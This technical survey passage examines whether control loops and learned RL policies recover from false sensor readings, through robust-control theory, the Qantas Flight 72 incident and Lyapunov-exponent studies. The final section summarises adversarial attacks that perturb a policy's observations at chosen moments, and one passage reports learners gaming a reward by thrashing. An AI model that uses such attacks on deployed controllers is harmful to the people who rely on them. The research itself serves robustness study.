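A better controller design can improve poor margins, but other limits come from the system and its sensors. One is the minimum noise amplification that Havre and Skogestad derived for fast instabilities. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) examined whether such limits also affect learned policies. The study used a simulated cart-pole with a camera and hid the upper part of the pole, so the controller could track only the position of one point at a chosen height. The lower the point, the more its movement reflects the cart's and the less it reveals about the pole's lean.

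The theory concerns the ratio between the motion that sensor noise causes and the noise itself. It measures each by the square root of its summed squares, and takes the noise signal for which the ratio is largest. For a linear system with one unstable growth factor p, this worst-case ratio is at least

|pq − 1| / |p − q|

where q depends on the height of the visible point and approaches p as that height falls to zero. With the cart-pole's dimensions, p is about 1.066 per step. The second column of the table below applies the formula to the four heights that Xu and colleagues tested.

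The Soft Actor-Critic policies were trained on the last 200 position estimates and earned one point of reward for each step before the pole leaned too far or the cart left its track, up to 500. The estimates were either exact, from a depth camera with a typical error of 0.03 per cent of the range, or from a colour camera with an error of 0.25 per cent.

| Height of visible point (m) | Least possible worst-case amplification | Average reward, exact | Average reward, depth camera | Average reward, colour camera |
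|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 420 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 500 | 500 | 252 |
| 0.8 | 2.9 | 500 | 471 | 125 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 89 | 93 | 81 |

The colour camera's error is the same at every height, but it does far more harm when the visible point is lower, as the formula would suggest. At a height of 0.7, however, the policies failed even with exact readings, which noise amplification can't directly explain. Xu and colleagues conjecture that in the hardest settings only a nearly optimal policy earns any useful reward, so the learner has little to build on.

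These errors are present at every step, so the results don't measure recovery from an isolated one. But in a linear loop, the worst-case ratio limits the effect of a single false reading, because the summed squares of the displacements can't exceed the ratio squared times δ². That sum is finite only if the displacements shrink to zero, so any controller with a finite ratio recovers. The formula only raises the minimum for that ratio, and one isolated reading may do much less harm than the worst-case noise.

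Xu and colleagues also tested a classical method that designs a linear controller for the worst case. It generally earned less reward than Soft Actor-Critic because its region of attraction, the set of starting states from which it recovers, was small. With the visible point at 0.9 and the depth camera, the median run lasted 3 steps, while at least a quarter of the runs lasted the full 500. The controller held the pole when the pole started nearly upright but lost it almost at once when it leaned further. Even with a model fitted to complete state data, the linear controller recovered only from initial leans of up to 8.9 degrees.

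### When the system is nonlinear

In a nonlinear system, stability under correct readings no longer implies input-to-state stability under false ones, but a weaker guarantee holds. Sanfelice and Teel note that if the physics and the policy are both continuous, and the undisturbed loop is asymptotically stable, then for any bounded set of starting states the loop can tolerate some positive level of sensor error without diverging. That level may be tiny. Most neural-network policies are continuous, but a walker's physics can be discontinuous when its feet hit the ground. The guarantee also requires a stable undisturbed loop, and Young and Pugeault's positive exponents cast doubt on that for the walker.

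In 1995, Freeman constructed a system for which no stronger guarantee is possible with ordinary feedback. Sanfelice and Teel describe it in rotated coordinates, η₁ and η₂, in which it looks harmless:

dη₁/dt = −η₁,  dη₂/dt = (η₁² + η₂²)η₂ + u

The first coordinate decays by itself. The second is unstable, but the controller can cancel the unstable term with u = −(η₁² + η₂²)η₂ − η₂, and the state then converges to zero from every starting point.

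The controller receives the original coordinates x and computes η by rotating x through an angle equal to the square of its distance from the origin. At a distance of 1,000, an error of only 0.0016 in that distance changes the angle by half a turn. The controller then computes η₂ with the wrong sign and pushes outwards with the force it should have used to push inwards. With η₁ near zero, η₂ now grows at a rate of about 2η₂³, so it becomes infinite in finite time. Starting from 1,000, this takes about a quarter of a millionth of a time unit. A tiny, extremely brief error can therefore send the state to infinity, provided the error shrinks as the state moves out, so that the angle stays half a turn off.

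According to Sanfelice and Teel, Freeman proved that no continuous controller without memory or a clock can prevent such an escape, even when the sensor errors are arbitrarily small. The example is artificial, since no real actuator has unlimited force and no real state becomes infinite, but it shows that a controller can stabilise a system from every starting state and still fail when the sensor errors are small.

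A controller with memory can avoid this problem. Sanfelice and Teel designed one that tracks a filtered version of the measured distance and reverses the sign of its action when that value reaches twice the level stored at the last update. The controller therefore reverses any action that keeps increasing the distance. This makes Freeman's system input-to-state stable, up to a leftover error. The designer can make that error as small as desired and doesn't need to know the size of the sensor errors in advance.

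Errors in the action are easier to handle than errors in the reading. *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization* (Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag, 2004) constructs controllers that are input-to-state stable with respect to actuator errors and also tolerate small observation noise. The result covers systems in which the action enters linearly and every state can be steered to the target. For a controller without memory, one false reading has the same effect as one wrong action, so this kind of result is relevant here. However, the bound then depends on the size of the action error, and a steep policy can turn a small δ into a large action error.

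### Stable controllers with no robustness

Recovery can also depend on whether the policy is continuous. At every step, *model predictive control* uses a model to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and then plans again. The best plan can change abruptly between neighbouring states, so the policy may be discontinuous. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003) gives cases in which such a controller is asymptotically stable in theory, yet arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the loop from converging. These cases involve either limits on the state or a short horizon combined with a requirement on where the plan must end. The same group developed the subject in a journal article, *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004).

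A loop with two state variables shows how this is possible. Its next state is (0, 0) if the first variable is exactly zero and (0, r) otherwise, where r is the current state's distance from the origin. From any start, the loop reaches the origin within two steps and never moves further away, so it is asymptotically stable. But if a disturbance adds one billionth to the first variable at every step, that variable is never exactly zero again, and from then on the state never gets closer to the origin.

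A single disturbance, though, delays this loop by at most a couple of steps. By the definition of asymptotic stability, the undisturbed loop converges from whatever state the disturbance leaves it in, provided that state lies in the region of attraction. The 2003 examples also keep the state well inside the region where the controller can find a plan. They are a serious warning about sensors with continual noise, but they don't show that one false reading can cause permanent failure. Permanent failure requires the error to push the state out of the region of attraction, as it did in the previous section when the actuator was at its limit, or to corrupt a memory that goes on producing wrong actions.

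### False data on Qantas Flight 72

Because sensors can fail, engineers often put a filter in front of the controller. On 7 October 2008, such a filter let false data through on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft had three units supplying the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the flight computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. Unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally.

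The filter compared the three values 25 times a second. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. A single short spike therefore had no effect. If a discrepancy lasted longer than a second, the computers stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without comparing them with unit 3 or applying the usual limit on sudden changes, so the filter did not remove a second spike that arrived at that moment.

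The manufacturer's simulations matched the first dive to a second spike from unit 1, which read 50.6 degrees when the true value was about 2.3. The average jumped to 26 degrees, and the computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The false value continued for about 400 milliseconds, or ten readings, after the holding period ended. When it stopped, the limit on sudden changes took effect again and slowed the return to the correct value, so the pitch-down command stayed active for about 1.8 seconds. During that time, the captain's inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

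The aircraft fell 690 feet over 23 seconds, and its altitude then recovered completely to 37,000 feet, with a pilot in the loop. The dive injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. Input-to-state stability includes a bound on the largest excursion because convergence alone does not rule out this kind of harm.

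The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had led to a pitch-down command. The aircraft's developers had not found the flaw in reviews, safety assessments or simulations. They could not have found it from gain and phase margins either, because those apply to a loop with fixed rules, and this filter switched rules depending on the timing of the errors. The manufacturer later redesigned the algorithm.

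## Measured divergence in trained controllers

A proof of recovery requires a model that an engineer can analyse, and there is no such model for a deep network that drives a walker through repeated foot impacts. Young and Pugeault instead measured how quickly displacements grow while the trained controller is running.

### The maximal exponent and the sum

Take two runs of the closed loop that start a distance d(0) apart, and let d(t) be the distance between them after t steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

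λ₁ = lim (t→∞) lim (d(0)→0) (1/t) · ln(d(t)/d(0))

λ₁ is the long-run growth rate of the product of the D's. Its definition takes the starting distance to zero before taking time to infinity, so λ₁ describes only displacements too small for the curvature of the physics or the policy to matter. In the one-number example, the system without control has λ₁ = ln 1.2 = 0.18, and the controller with gain 0.7 lowers it to ln 0.5 = −0.69.

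A system with N state variables has N Lyapunov exponents. The control loop stretches and squeezes a tiny ball of starting states into an ellipsoid, and each exponent is the growth rate of one axis. The maximal exponent is the growth rate of the fastest-growing axis, and the sum of all N is the growth rate of the ellipsoid's volume.

Young and Pugeault call a loop stable if λ₁ and the sum are both negative, unstable if both are positive, and chaotic if λ₁ is positive and the sum negative. In a chaotic loop, neighbouring runs separate exponentially but remain within a limited region.

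The signs alone can't establish that last property. Suppose one state variable grows by 20 per cent per step and another halves. The exponents, 0.18 and −0.69, have a negative sum, but the state grows without bound. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, likewise point out that a system with an unstable equilibrium can have a positive maximal exponent without being chaotic. This matters little for the walker, because gravity, the ground and its joints limit nearly every state variable except its horizontal position.

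### Benettin's method

To estimate the exponents, Young and Pugeault used a procedure that Benettin and colleagues published in 1980:

1. Draw a starting state, and make one copy for each number in the state, with that number shifted by 10⁻⁴. For the walker, this gives 18 copies.
2. Run the original and all the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
3. Record how much each displacement has grown, then make the displacements perpendicular to each other again and reset their lengths to 10⁻⁴.
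4. Repeat until the run has lasted 1,000 steps, and average the logarithms of the growth factors.

Without the third step, all 18 displacements would soon point in the direction of fastest growth, and the method could find only one exponent. Resetting the displacements every 10 steps also keeps them from becoming so large that they stop growing. A displacement that grows fivefold between resets, from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, contributes ln(5)/10, or about 0.16 per step.

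Young and Pugeault trained three policies per algorithm and task, each from a different random seed. They repeated the procedure from 20 starting states for each policy.

λ₁ is defined over infinite time, but a computer can only estimate it over a finite time. Kuznetsov, Alexeeva and Leonov (2014), in *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations*, object that researchers usually don't justify the time they choose, even though such estimates can jump unexpectedly. Young and Pugeault did check their settings. They varied the number of resets from 1 to 100 and the number of starting states from 1 to 20, and report that the estimates had converged by the upper end of each range.

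The choice of units matters little to the exponents, even though a shift of 10⁻⁴ can mean a tenth of a millimetre or a ten-thousandth of a radian, depending on the number shifted. Kuznetsov and colleagues prove that smooth changes of coordinates leave the exponents of a bounded trajectory unchanged, because the effect on the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Divergence is harder to measure for Dreamer V3 than for the other two algorithms. Young and Pugeault describe displacing the physical state but not the policy's memory, which is also part of the loop's state. They also don't say whether the original and its copies used the same random draws for the random part of the memory. If the draws differed, they alone would separate the runs, and the estimated exponent could be positive even for a loop that damps every displacement. This matters most on the simple tasks, where Dreamer's exponents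 are small.

### Exponents on seven tasks

Three of the tasks are simple: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up from below. On these, SAC and TD3 had negative maximal exponents, so nearby runs converged, while Dreamer V3 had small positive ones. On the other four tasks, in which the walker stands, walks or runs and the cheetah runs, all three algorithms had positive maximal exponents, but the sum of the exponents was negative.

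Young and Pugeault give exact values of the exponent λ₁ for Dreamer. The last two columns of the table below show the time a displacement takes to double, ln(2)/λ₁, and to grow from 10⁻⁴ to 1, ln(10⁴)/λ₁.

| Task | Average reward | Maximal exponent | Steps to double | Steps from 10⁻⁴ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 0.0326 | 21 | 283 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 978.6 | 0.0249 | 28 | 370 |
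| Cart-pole, swing-up | 781.4 | 0.0149 | 47 | 618 |
| Walker, stand | 973.0 | 0.1688 | 4.1 | 55 |
| Walker, walk | 948.6 | 0.1614 | 4.3 | 57 |
| Walker, run | 646.3 | 0.1345 | 5.2 | 68 |
| Cheetah, run | 737.7 | 0.0337 | 21 | 273 |

These conversions assume the exponents are rates per step. Young and Pugeault's definition divides by t, which counts steps, and one of their plots supports this reading. It shows a SAC walker that starts with its torso angle shifted by 5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees, or about 9 millionths of a radian. The rewards clearly separate after about 50 steps. To reach a tenth of a radian in that time, the displacement has to grow at about 0.19 per step, which is close to Dreamer's figure. The walker acts 40 times a second, so if 0.1614 were a rate per second, growth from 10⁻⁴ to 1 would take about 2,300 steps, more than twice the length of an episode.

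If the figure is per step, 57 time steps is 1.4 seconds of walking, and a starting error a million times smaller would add only about two seconds.

Across the seven tasks, the exponent is a poor predictor of the policy's reward. Standing has the highest exponent and the second-highest reward, while swing-up has the lowest exponent but only a middling reward.

Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that takes no action and found a maximal exponent of 0 on every task. They conclude that the environments don't amplify small displacements by themselves and that the trained networks change the loop's stability. But without control, the walker collapses and the pole on the cart falls, so the walker's zero exponent describes a body lying on the floor. A zero exponent means only that displacements neither grow nor shrink exponentially in the long run, which can be true even when the controller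 fails the task completely.

The walker's maximal exponent can't be negative under any policy that uses the Control Suite's standard observations, because they leave out the walker's horizontal position. If the walker starts a centimetre further along the track, the policy takes exactly the same actions and the walker stays a centimetre ahead, so one of its 18 exponents is always zero. The cart-pole policies could converge fully because their target fixes every number in the state. A fair test for the walker is whether its maximal exponent is clearly above zero, and at 0.16 it is.

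### Rewards after a small displacement

Diverging states matter less if the rewards stay the same. Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the rewards by treating their sequence as a one-dimensional trajectory. The reward exponents were negative on the three simple tasks and positive on the walker and cheetah tasks.

On the simple tasks, Dreamer's states drifted apart while its rewards converged. For a tiny displacement, the difference in reward is the displacement times the slope of the reward function, so it should normally grow as fast as the displacement. The exception is where the reward function is nearly flat, as it is close to its maximum. For example, the reward barely changes as a pole wobbles slightly around the upright position.

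On the walking task, they also measured total reward directly. They displaced the starting state of a SAC walker by varying amounts in one fixed direction and plotted each episode's total reward against the size of the displacement. The curve is jagged. Displacements of nearly equal size can lead to very different totals, and the worst runs lose much of their reward even though the policy performs well on average.

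This curve is better evidence of harm than any exponent because it shows runs that went badly, but it doesn't show that small errors make the walker worse on average. A slight displacement only gives the walker a different starting state, and there is no reason to expect the policy to do worse from there than from the original one. A tiny error may just as well turn a bad run into a good one. Chaos does make it impossible to know in advance which runs will go badly.

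It is hard to tell from the published averages how often the controllers fail. Young and Pugeault's comparison of the algorithms uses interquartile means, which drop the best and worst quarters of the results. If a policy failed in one run out of five, the interquartile mean might not show it. An engineer working on a robot that can fall would mostly want to know about the worst quarter.

### When returns become fractal

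Young and Pugeault describe the jagged curve as a fractal and link it to a theorem by Wang and colleagues. The theorem weighs the growth of displacements against the discount factor. After t steps, a displacement δ has grown to about δe^(λ₁t), while discounting has reduced the weight of its effect on the reward to γ^t. The combined effect is proportional to

δ · e^((λ₁ + ln γ)t)

If λ₁ is below −ln γ, this shrinks with time, and a small displacement has a proportionately small effect on the discounted total. If λ₁ is above −ln γ, the effect keeps growing until the two runs are as far apart as they can get. The theorem then guarantees only that the total changes by at most a constant times δ^α, with

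α = −ln γ / λ₁

Young and Pugeault trained their policies with γ = 0.99, which gives a threshold of about 0.01, and every exponent in the table is above it. For Dreamer's walker on the walking task, α is 0.062, so making the displacement a million times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of only 2.4.

One of Wang and colleagues' examples shows that such a weak bound can be accurate. The state is a single number that the policy multiplies by a constant θ above 1 at each step, up to a limit of 1, and the cost at each step is the size of the state. If the state starts at exactly zero, it stays there and the total cost is zero. If it starts at one hundred-millionth, with θ = 1.2 and γ = 0.99, the total cost is at least about 36 out of a possible 100. This difference comes from an unstable equilibrium at zero, not from chaos.

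Wang and colleagues' main result is about training. It describes how the total changes with the *policy's parameters*, so the displacement is a small adjustment to the network. If the total is fractal in the parameters, it has no slope for a learning algorithm to follow. A companion theorem, which is the one relevant to Young and Pugeault's curve, gives the same exponent α for changes in the starting state.

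Both theorems limit how rough the total can be, but they don't prove that it is rough. If the cost is the same everywhere, the total is perfectly smooth however chaotic the system is. Wang and colleagues gave small networks random parameters and examined the total along one direction. For a pendulum, the curve was smooth. For an acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for its chaotic motion, it became steadily rougher as γ rose, and they estimated α at 0.43 when γ was 0.9. For a simulated hopping robot, the curve was almost straight at γ = 0.8 and completely jagged at 0.99. These networks were untrained, so the experiments show what a learner may face early in training rather than how a finished policy behaves.

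The theorems also assume an infinite, discounted total, whereas Young and Pugeault's curve shows the undiscounted total over 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues note that a finite total is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable, but this smoothness has no practical value here. At an exponential growth rate of 0.1614 per step, a displacement could in principle grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰ over an episode, so the curve would look smooth only at a scale too fine for a computer to represent.

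### From divergence to "cannot correct itself"

The exponents come from displaced states, and a false reading produces such a displacement whenever it changes the action in a direction that grows. If this is accepted, the remaining question is whether a positive exponent means that the loop cannot correct errors.

It can correct them very well. Suppose the controller in the one-number example ignores how far x is from zero and always pushes inwards with a strength of 0.1:

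x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.1 if x(t) > 0,  x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.1 if x(t) < 0

From x = 0.4, the state moves through 0.38, 0.36 and 0.33, and after eight steps it is within 0.1 of zero, where it stays. Any start within 0.5 of zero ends up in the same range. Yet the distance between two nearby states on the same side of zero always grows by 20 per cent per step, so λ₁ is 0.18, slightly higher than for Dreamer's walker. Two runs that start a millionth apart are unrelated after about 65 steps, although both are still close to the target.

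If the sensor reports the wrong sign once, at the worst moment, when x = 0.1, the controller pushes outwards and the state jumps to 0.22. Two steps later it is back within 0.1. No single false reading of any size can do worse, because the push is always 0.1. The loop therefore recovers from every isolated sensor error, in the sense that it stays near its target, even though it is chaotic as measured by the exponent.

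The example with a limited actuator showed the opposite combination. Its loop halved every displacement near the target, but one false reading at x = 4 made it fail permanently. A positive exponent is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for permanent failure after a single error. The exponent describes only how very small displacements grow or shrink, and permanent failure depends on large ones.

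Dreamer's cart-pole seems to be a case of the first kind. Its exponent is positive, but the policy scores 978.6 out of 1,000 at keeping up a pole that would fall without control. Young and Pugeault observe that the states keep circling within a region of high reward instead of settling. To keep them there, the policy must constantly correct the pole's larger movements, although it lets tiny ones grow.

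Young and Pugeault word their conclusion differently in their conference slides. They state that nobody can accurately predict the long-term states from an approximate observation, and that a single displacement of the state can substantially reduce performance. The first statement follows almost directly from a positive exponent. It concerns an observer forecasting the robot's movements, whose error has no effect on the robot. Someone who knows the state of Dreamer's walker to within 10⁻⁴ can forecast its posture for about a second, but that limit is little evidence of whether it will still be walking in a minute.

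Two runs of a chaotic system can diverge and still have the same average reward. The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, follows the rule s(t+1) = 4s(t)(1 − s(t)), with s between 0 and 1. Its Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, so two runs that start 10⁻⁴ apart become unrelated after about 13 steps. But nearly all runs share the same long-run distribution, with more time spent near 0 and 1 than in the middle. If s were the reward, these runs would all have a long-run average reward of one half.

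In *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026) prove a bound on how much a change in the starting state can alter the probability distribution of the total reward. They cite Young and Pugeault on the difficulty of long-range prediction under chaos, but they study this distribution instead of a single run. Their theorem assumes that moving the starting state by a distance d changes the distribution of the next state by at most K·d, measured by the average distance that probability has to move. If γK is below 1, where γ is the discount factor, the distribution of the discounted total reward changes by at most a fixed multiple of d. A small displacement then changes the odds of a good run only slightly, even if it completely changes the run itself.

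This result doesn't cover Young and Pugeault's experiments. In a fully observed system without randomness, there is no spread of possible next states to smooth out differences, so K is the factor by which the loop can stretch a displacement. If the loop is chaotic, γK is usually above 1. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that practical systems nearly always contain some noise, which would make their condition reasonable. That seems plausible for a real walking robot, but they didn't test one.

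### Averages that hide the worst case

Young and Pugeault's exponents are averages over 1,000 steps and over 20 starting states. A guarantee needs the highest rate, not the average. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, calculate a *finite-time* exponent σ for each starting state, which measures the greatest stretching over the next T steps. If σ is at most σ_max throughout a convex region, then any two starts in that region satisfy

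distance after T steps ≤ e^(σ_max·T) · starting distance

For two runs to be within 0.1 of each other after 50 steps with σ_max = 0.16, they must start within about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of each other. If σ is 0.3 at a single spot in the region, they must start within 3 × 10⁻⁸, although the average may hardly change. Similarly, SAC's negative average on the cart-pole doesn't rule out starting states from which displacements grow for a while. The highest rate in an 18-dimensional region is hard to find by sampling, especially if foot impacts make the stretching change abruptly.

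Nasir and Zenati also argue that divergence is desirable in some places. When a robot is heading towards an obstacle, a good policy steers it past on the left if it is slightly left of centre, and on the right if it is slightly right. Two almost identical starts end up far apart, and both robots are safe. Nasir and Zenati therefore expect a safe policy to have high finite-time exponents along the edges of obstacles, and they use the average exponent there to measure how strongly the policy avoids danger. A walker that must choose which foot to step with after a stumble may well have similar dividing lines.

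### When the sign of the exponent misleads

Even the sign of λ₁ doesn't always determine whether a trajectory is stable. The exponent is computed from a linear approximation along the trajectory. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that the trajectory is asymptotically stable if all exponents of this approximation are negative and the approximation is *regular*, a condition on how the growth rates in different directions combine. The approximation is regular if D is constant or periodic.

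In 1930, Perron showed that this condition matters by constructing a system with two state variables, which *Lyapunov exponents sign inversions (Perron effects) and chaos* describes. The exponents of the approximation are negative, but the solution is unstable, and nearly all solutions close to it have positive exponents.

In Perron's example, a displacement shrinks and grows in alternating stretches, each far longer than the one before. An initial displacement shrinks so much before each stretch of growth that it never regains its original size. But the linear approximation omits a small squared term that keeps adding new displacements. Those added just before a long stretch of growth have not gone through the earlier shrinking, so they grow large.

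A positive exponent doesn't always indicate instability or chaos, either. *Lyapunov spectra behavior for linear discrete-time systems under small perturbations* (2021) notes that arbitrarily small changes to a varying D can turn negative exponents positive in discrete time as well as continuous time.

For the policies measured here, this is probably a gap in the proof rather than an error in the results. SAC's cart-pole comes to rest, which makes D constant, and a walker with a steady gait would have a repeating D. Both cases are regular. Regularity is in doubt for walkers that never settle into a cycle, but *Differences and similarities in the analysis of Lorenz, Chen, and Lu systems* (2014) points to a theorem by Oseledets under which the linear approximation is regular with probability 1, provided that the system's rules don't change with time and the starting state follows the system's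 long-run distribution. Young and Pugeault also plotted runs that visibly separate, and this evidence doesn't depend on the linear approximation.

### Newer measurements

The closest thing to a replication is Young and Pugeault's own *GIFT* (2026), a paper on making trained policies more stable. They first measured ordinary SAC and PPO policies on a newer version of the Control Suite, using 100 starting states. They calculated the product of the D's directly, so they didn't have to choose a displacement size. They tested a three-dimensional humanoid as well as the walker. The table shows the results before any stabilising.

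| Task | SAC reward | SAC exponent | PPO reward | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 975.7 | 0.066 | 960.5 | 0.046 |
| Walker, run | 758.8 | 0.084 | 656.2 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid, stand | 937.1 | 0.065 | 83.5 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, walk | 919.6 | 0.192 | 27.6 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid, run | 282.1 | 0.206 | 11.8 | 0.010 |

The exponents are positive again, which makes it less likely that the 2024 results came from one method of estimation. But when the SAC walker walks, displacements take about 10 steps to double, compared with about four for Dreamer's walker. Since the algorithm, the simulator and the method all differ, the two papers can't show which of these accounts for the gap.

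A controller can have a low exponent and still fail at its task, so the exponent alone can mislead an engineer who is choosing between policies. PPO never learned the humanoid tasks. Its policy for the walking task can't walk and earned 27.6 points out of 1,000, while SAC's earned 919.6. Yet the PPO policy's exponent is a sixteenth of the SAC policy's.

A very low positive exponent is also weak evidence of chaos, because a displacement can produce one without growing exponentially. If a displacement grows tenfold early in a 1,000-step run and then stays constant, the estimate is ln(10)/1000, or about 0.002. If it grows in proportion to time, the estimate is about 0.007. The PPO policy for the standing walker task scored 959.2 with an exponent of 0.0084 ± 0.0016. This is the best evidence so far that a deep policy can perform a walker task well with little or no chaos, though standing is the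 easiest of the three walker tasks.

The *GIFT* paper also describes a SAC humanoid that loses its balance while walking, which Young and Pugeault attribute to unstable dynamics. The fall happened without any sensor error, so it shows that a high-scoring policy can leave the region from which it can keep walking. An error at the wrong moment could presumably make this happen sooner. The humanoid that stays upright from the same starting position uses a differently trained policy, so the comparison can't show what one false reading would have changed.

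### Unstable states that a policy can control

Other research seeks out instability. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (Shah, Chung and colleagues, 2026) rewards a learner for reaching states in which displacements would grow quickly if the policy did not respond to them. It uses *open-loop* exponents. The policy chooses its actions as usual, but the calculation treats those actions as fixed, so the growth depends on the product of the A's instead of the D's. In the one-number example with gain 0.7, the same system under the same controller has an open-loop exponent of 0.18 and a closed-loop exponent of −0.69.

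With no other reward, learners swung up and balanced a cart-pole, a double pendulum and a triple pendulum, and got a simple humanoid figure to stand. Their final height, averaged over ten runs, was within 2 per cent of full height on all four tasks. Shah and colleagues then added a reward for forward speed and applied the method to the Control Suite's walker, which learned to run upright with its torso at an average height of 1.19 metres. A walker trained on speed alone was almost as fast, but it scooted along the ground with its torso at 0.46 metres.

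The passive walker's exponent of 0 is a poor baseline for trained policies because it comes from a body on the floor, which is mostly stable without feedback. A walking robot has to stay upright, where it is unstable without feedback. A better baseline would be the open-loop exponent along the trained walker's path. If that exponent were far above 0.16, the policy would be suppressing most of the growth in displacements, and if it were below 0.16, the policy would be adding to it. Young and Pugeault's data don't distinguish between these cases.

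Seeking instability can also cause problems. Some of Shah and colleagues' learners collected reward by spinning their joints freely or thrashing about, and the researchers had to add friction to the joints to stop this. They report only the height, speed and reward of the finished policies, not their closed-loop exponents, so their upright runner may be just as chaotic as Dreamer's walker.

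## Tests that disturb a learned controller briefly

Lyapunov exponents describe infinitesimal displacements. A more direct way to study recovery is to give a trained controller a brief but large error and check whether it still does its task. Such a test can show whether the robot falls, but not whether the loop returns to the trajectory it would have followed without the error.

### A two-step error on the cart-pole

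One of the disturbance tests by Glossop and colleagues comes closest to a single false reading. They trained policies with PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP to balance a simulated cart-pole, then corrupted the observations for two consecutive steps without changing the true state. RARL and RAP are designed for robustness. RARL trains the policy against a second learner that disturbs the system, and RAP trains it against a population of such adversaries.

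The two-step false readings had no significant effect on any of the four policies, even at very high magnitudes. Large enough two-step errors in the action, or two-step taps on the pole, did make the policies fail. The table compares these results with those for longer disturbances.

| Disturbance | Added to the observations | Added to the actions | Taps on the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step impulse | No significant effect | Sharp drop in score | Sharp drop in score |
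| Random noise at every step | All four coped well | All four coped well | Score fell steadily as noise increased |
| Constant error from the third step on | Steep drop once the policy lost the pole | PPO nearly ideal up to 5 newtons, then a steep drop | Large drop even for small forces |
| Repeating sawtooth wave | Score quickly fell to zero | PPO coped best, SAC worse | Low scores for all four |

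A sawtooth wave rises steadily to a peak, drops back instantly and repeats. If it rises from zero, its average is half its peak, so the policy receives a constant bias as well as a changing error. Random noise averages to zero. This difference may be why the policies coped with noise but not with the sawtooth.

In a blog post about the same tests, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, Glossop (2022) suggests that the false readings did little harm because they lasted only two steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because two steps of wrong actions were enough to make the pole fall.

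The score is also an average over a run of up to 250 steps, and then over 25 runs, rather than a count of recoveries. Each step scores highest when the cart-pole is at its target and the policy uses little force. A run ends early if the policy fails, and Glossop warns that SAC sometimes scored higher than the others because it failed quickly. Still, a fall would almost certainly have raised or lowered the score, so a score that stays flat as the false readings get larger is good evidence that the pole stayed up.

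The bigger weakness is that every run started from the same state and the error always came two steps in. The 25 runs therefore repeat one test and don't sample the situations in which a sensor might fail. Even 25 runs without a failure, with errors at random moments, would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 11 per cent.

### Why wrong actions did more harm than false readings

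If a controller has no memory, a false reading affects the system only through the action it causes, so an experimenter who can add any error to the action can reproduce all of a false reading's effects. If two-step errors in the action made the pole fall and two-step false readings didn't, the tested readings must never have caused the harmful actions.

The size of the action errors is the most likely reason. One of Glossop's illustrations shows an action error of 110 newtons. According to Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, the simulator adds such errors to the command between the controller and the robot. The total force can therefore exceed anything the policy would command. A false reading can't have this effect, however large it is, because it only changes what the policy commands.

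Yuan and colleagues don't give a force limit for the cart-pole, so it is uncertain whether 110 newtons exceeds the policy's own limit. In the test with a constant error, PPO kept the pole almost perfectly balanced against an extra force of up to 5 newtons. To do that, it had to push back with about 5 newtons on average, so its limit was at least that high. Its performance collapsed at larger forces, perhaps because it had reached its limit, or perhaps because it responded too weakly. If the limit was close to 5 newtons, the 110-newton error was about 22 times the policy's maximum force.

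A fairer comparison would restrict the injected actions to the policy's own range. Until someone runs that comparison, the impulse tests don't show that these policies handle sensor errors better than actuator errors in general. Glossop and colleagues conclude from the full set of disturbances that the policies handle actuator errors better, mainly because the policies did so badly when false readings continued.

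### When an adversary picks the moment

The cart-pole test disturbed the controller at an arbitrary moment. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) looked for the most damaging moment. Their adversary alters what the policy observes, but never the true state, and tries to do as much damage as possible in as few steps as possible.

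One method of choosing when to intervene uses a learned model of the system to predict where each possible wrong action would lead a few steps later, and intervenes only if the predicted damage is large enough. The other trains a separate policy to decide when to intervene, using the victim's lost reward as that policy's reward and limiting the number of interventions.

The tests covered TORCS (a car-racing simulator), two Atari games, and four simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine: a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. The table shows how many steps a successful attack altered. Its last column shows Sun and colleagues' rerun of a 2017 method by Lin and others.

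| Task | Moment chosen by prediction | Moment chosen by a trained adversary | Rerun of the 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Inverted pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1 | – |
| Walker | – | 3 | – |
| Cheetah | – | 5 | – |

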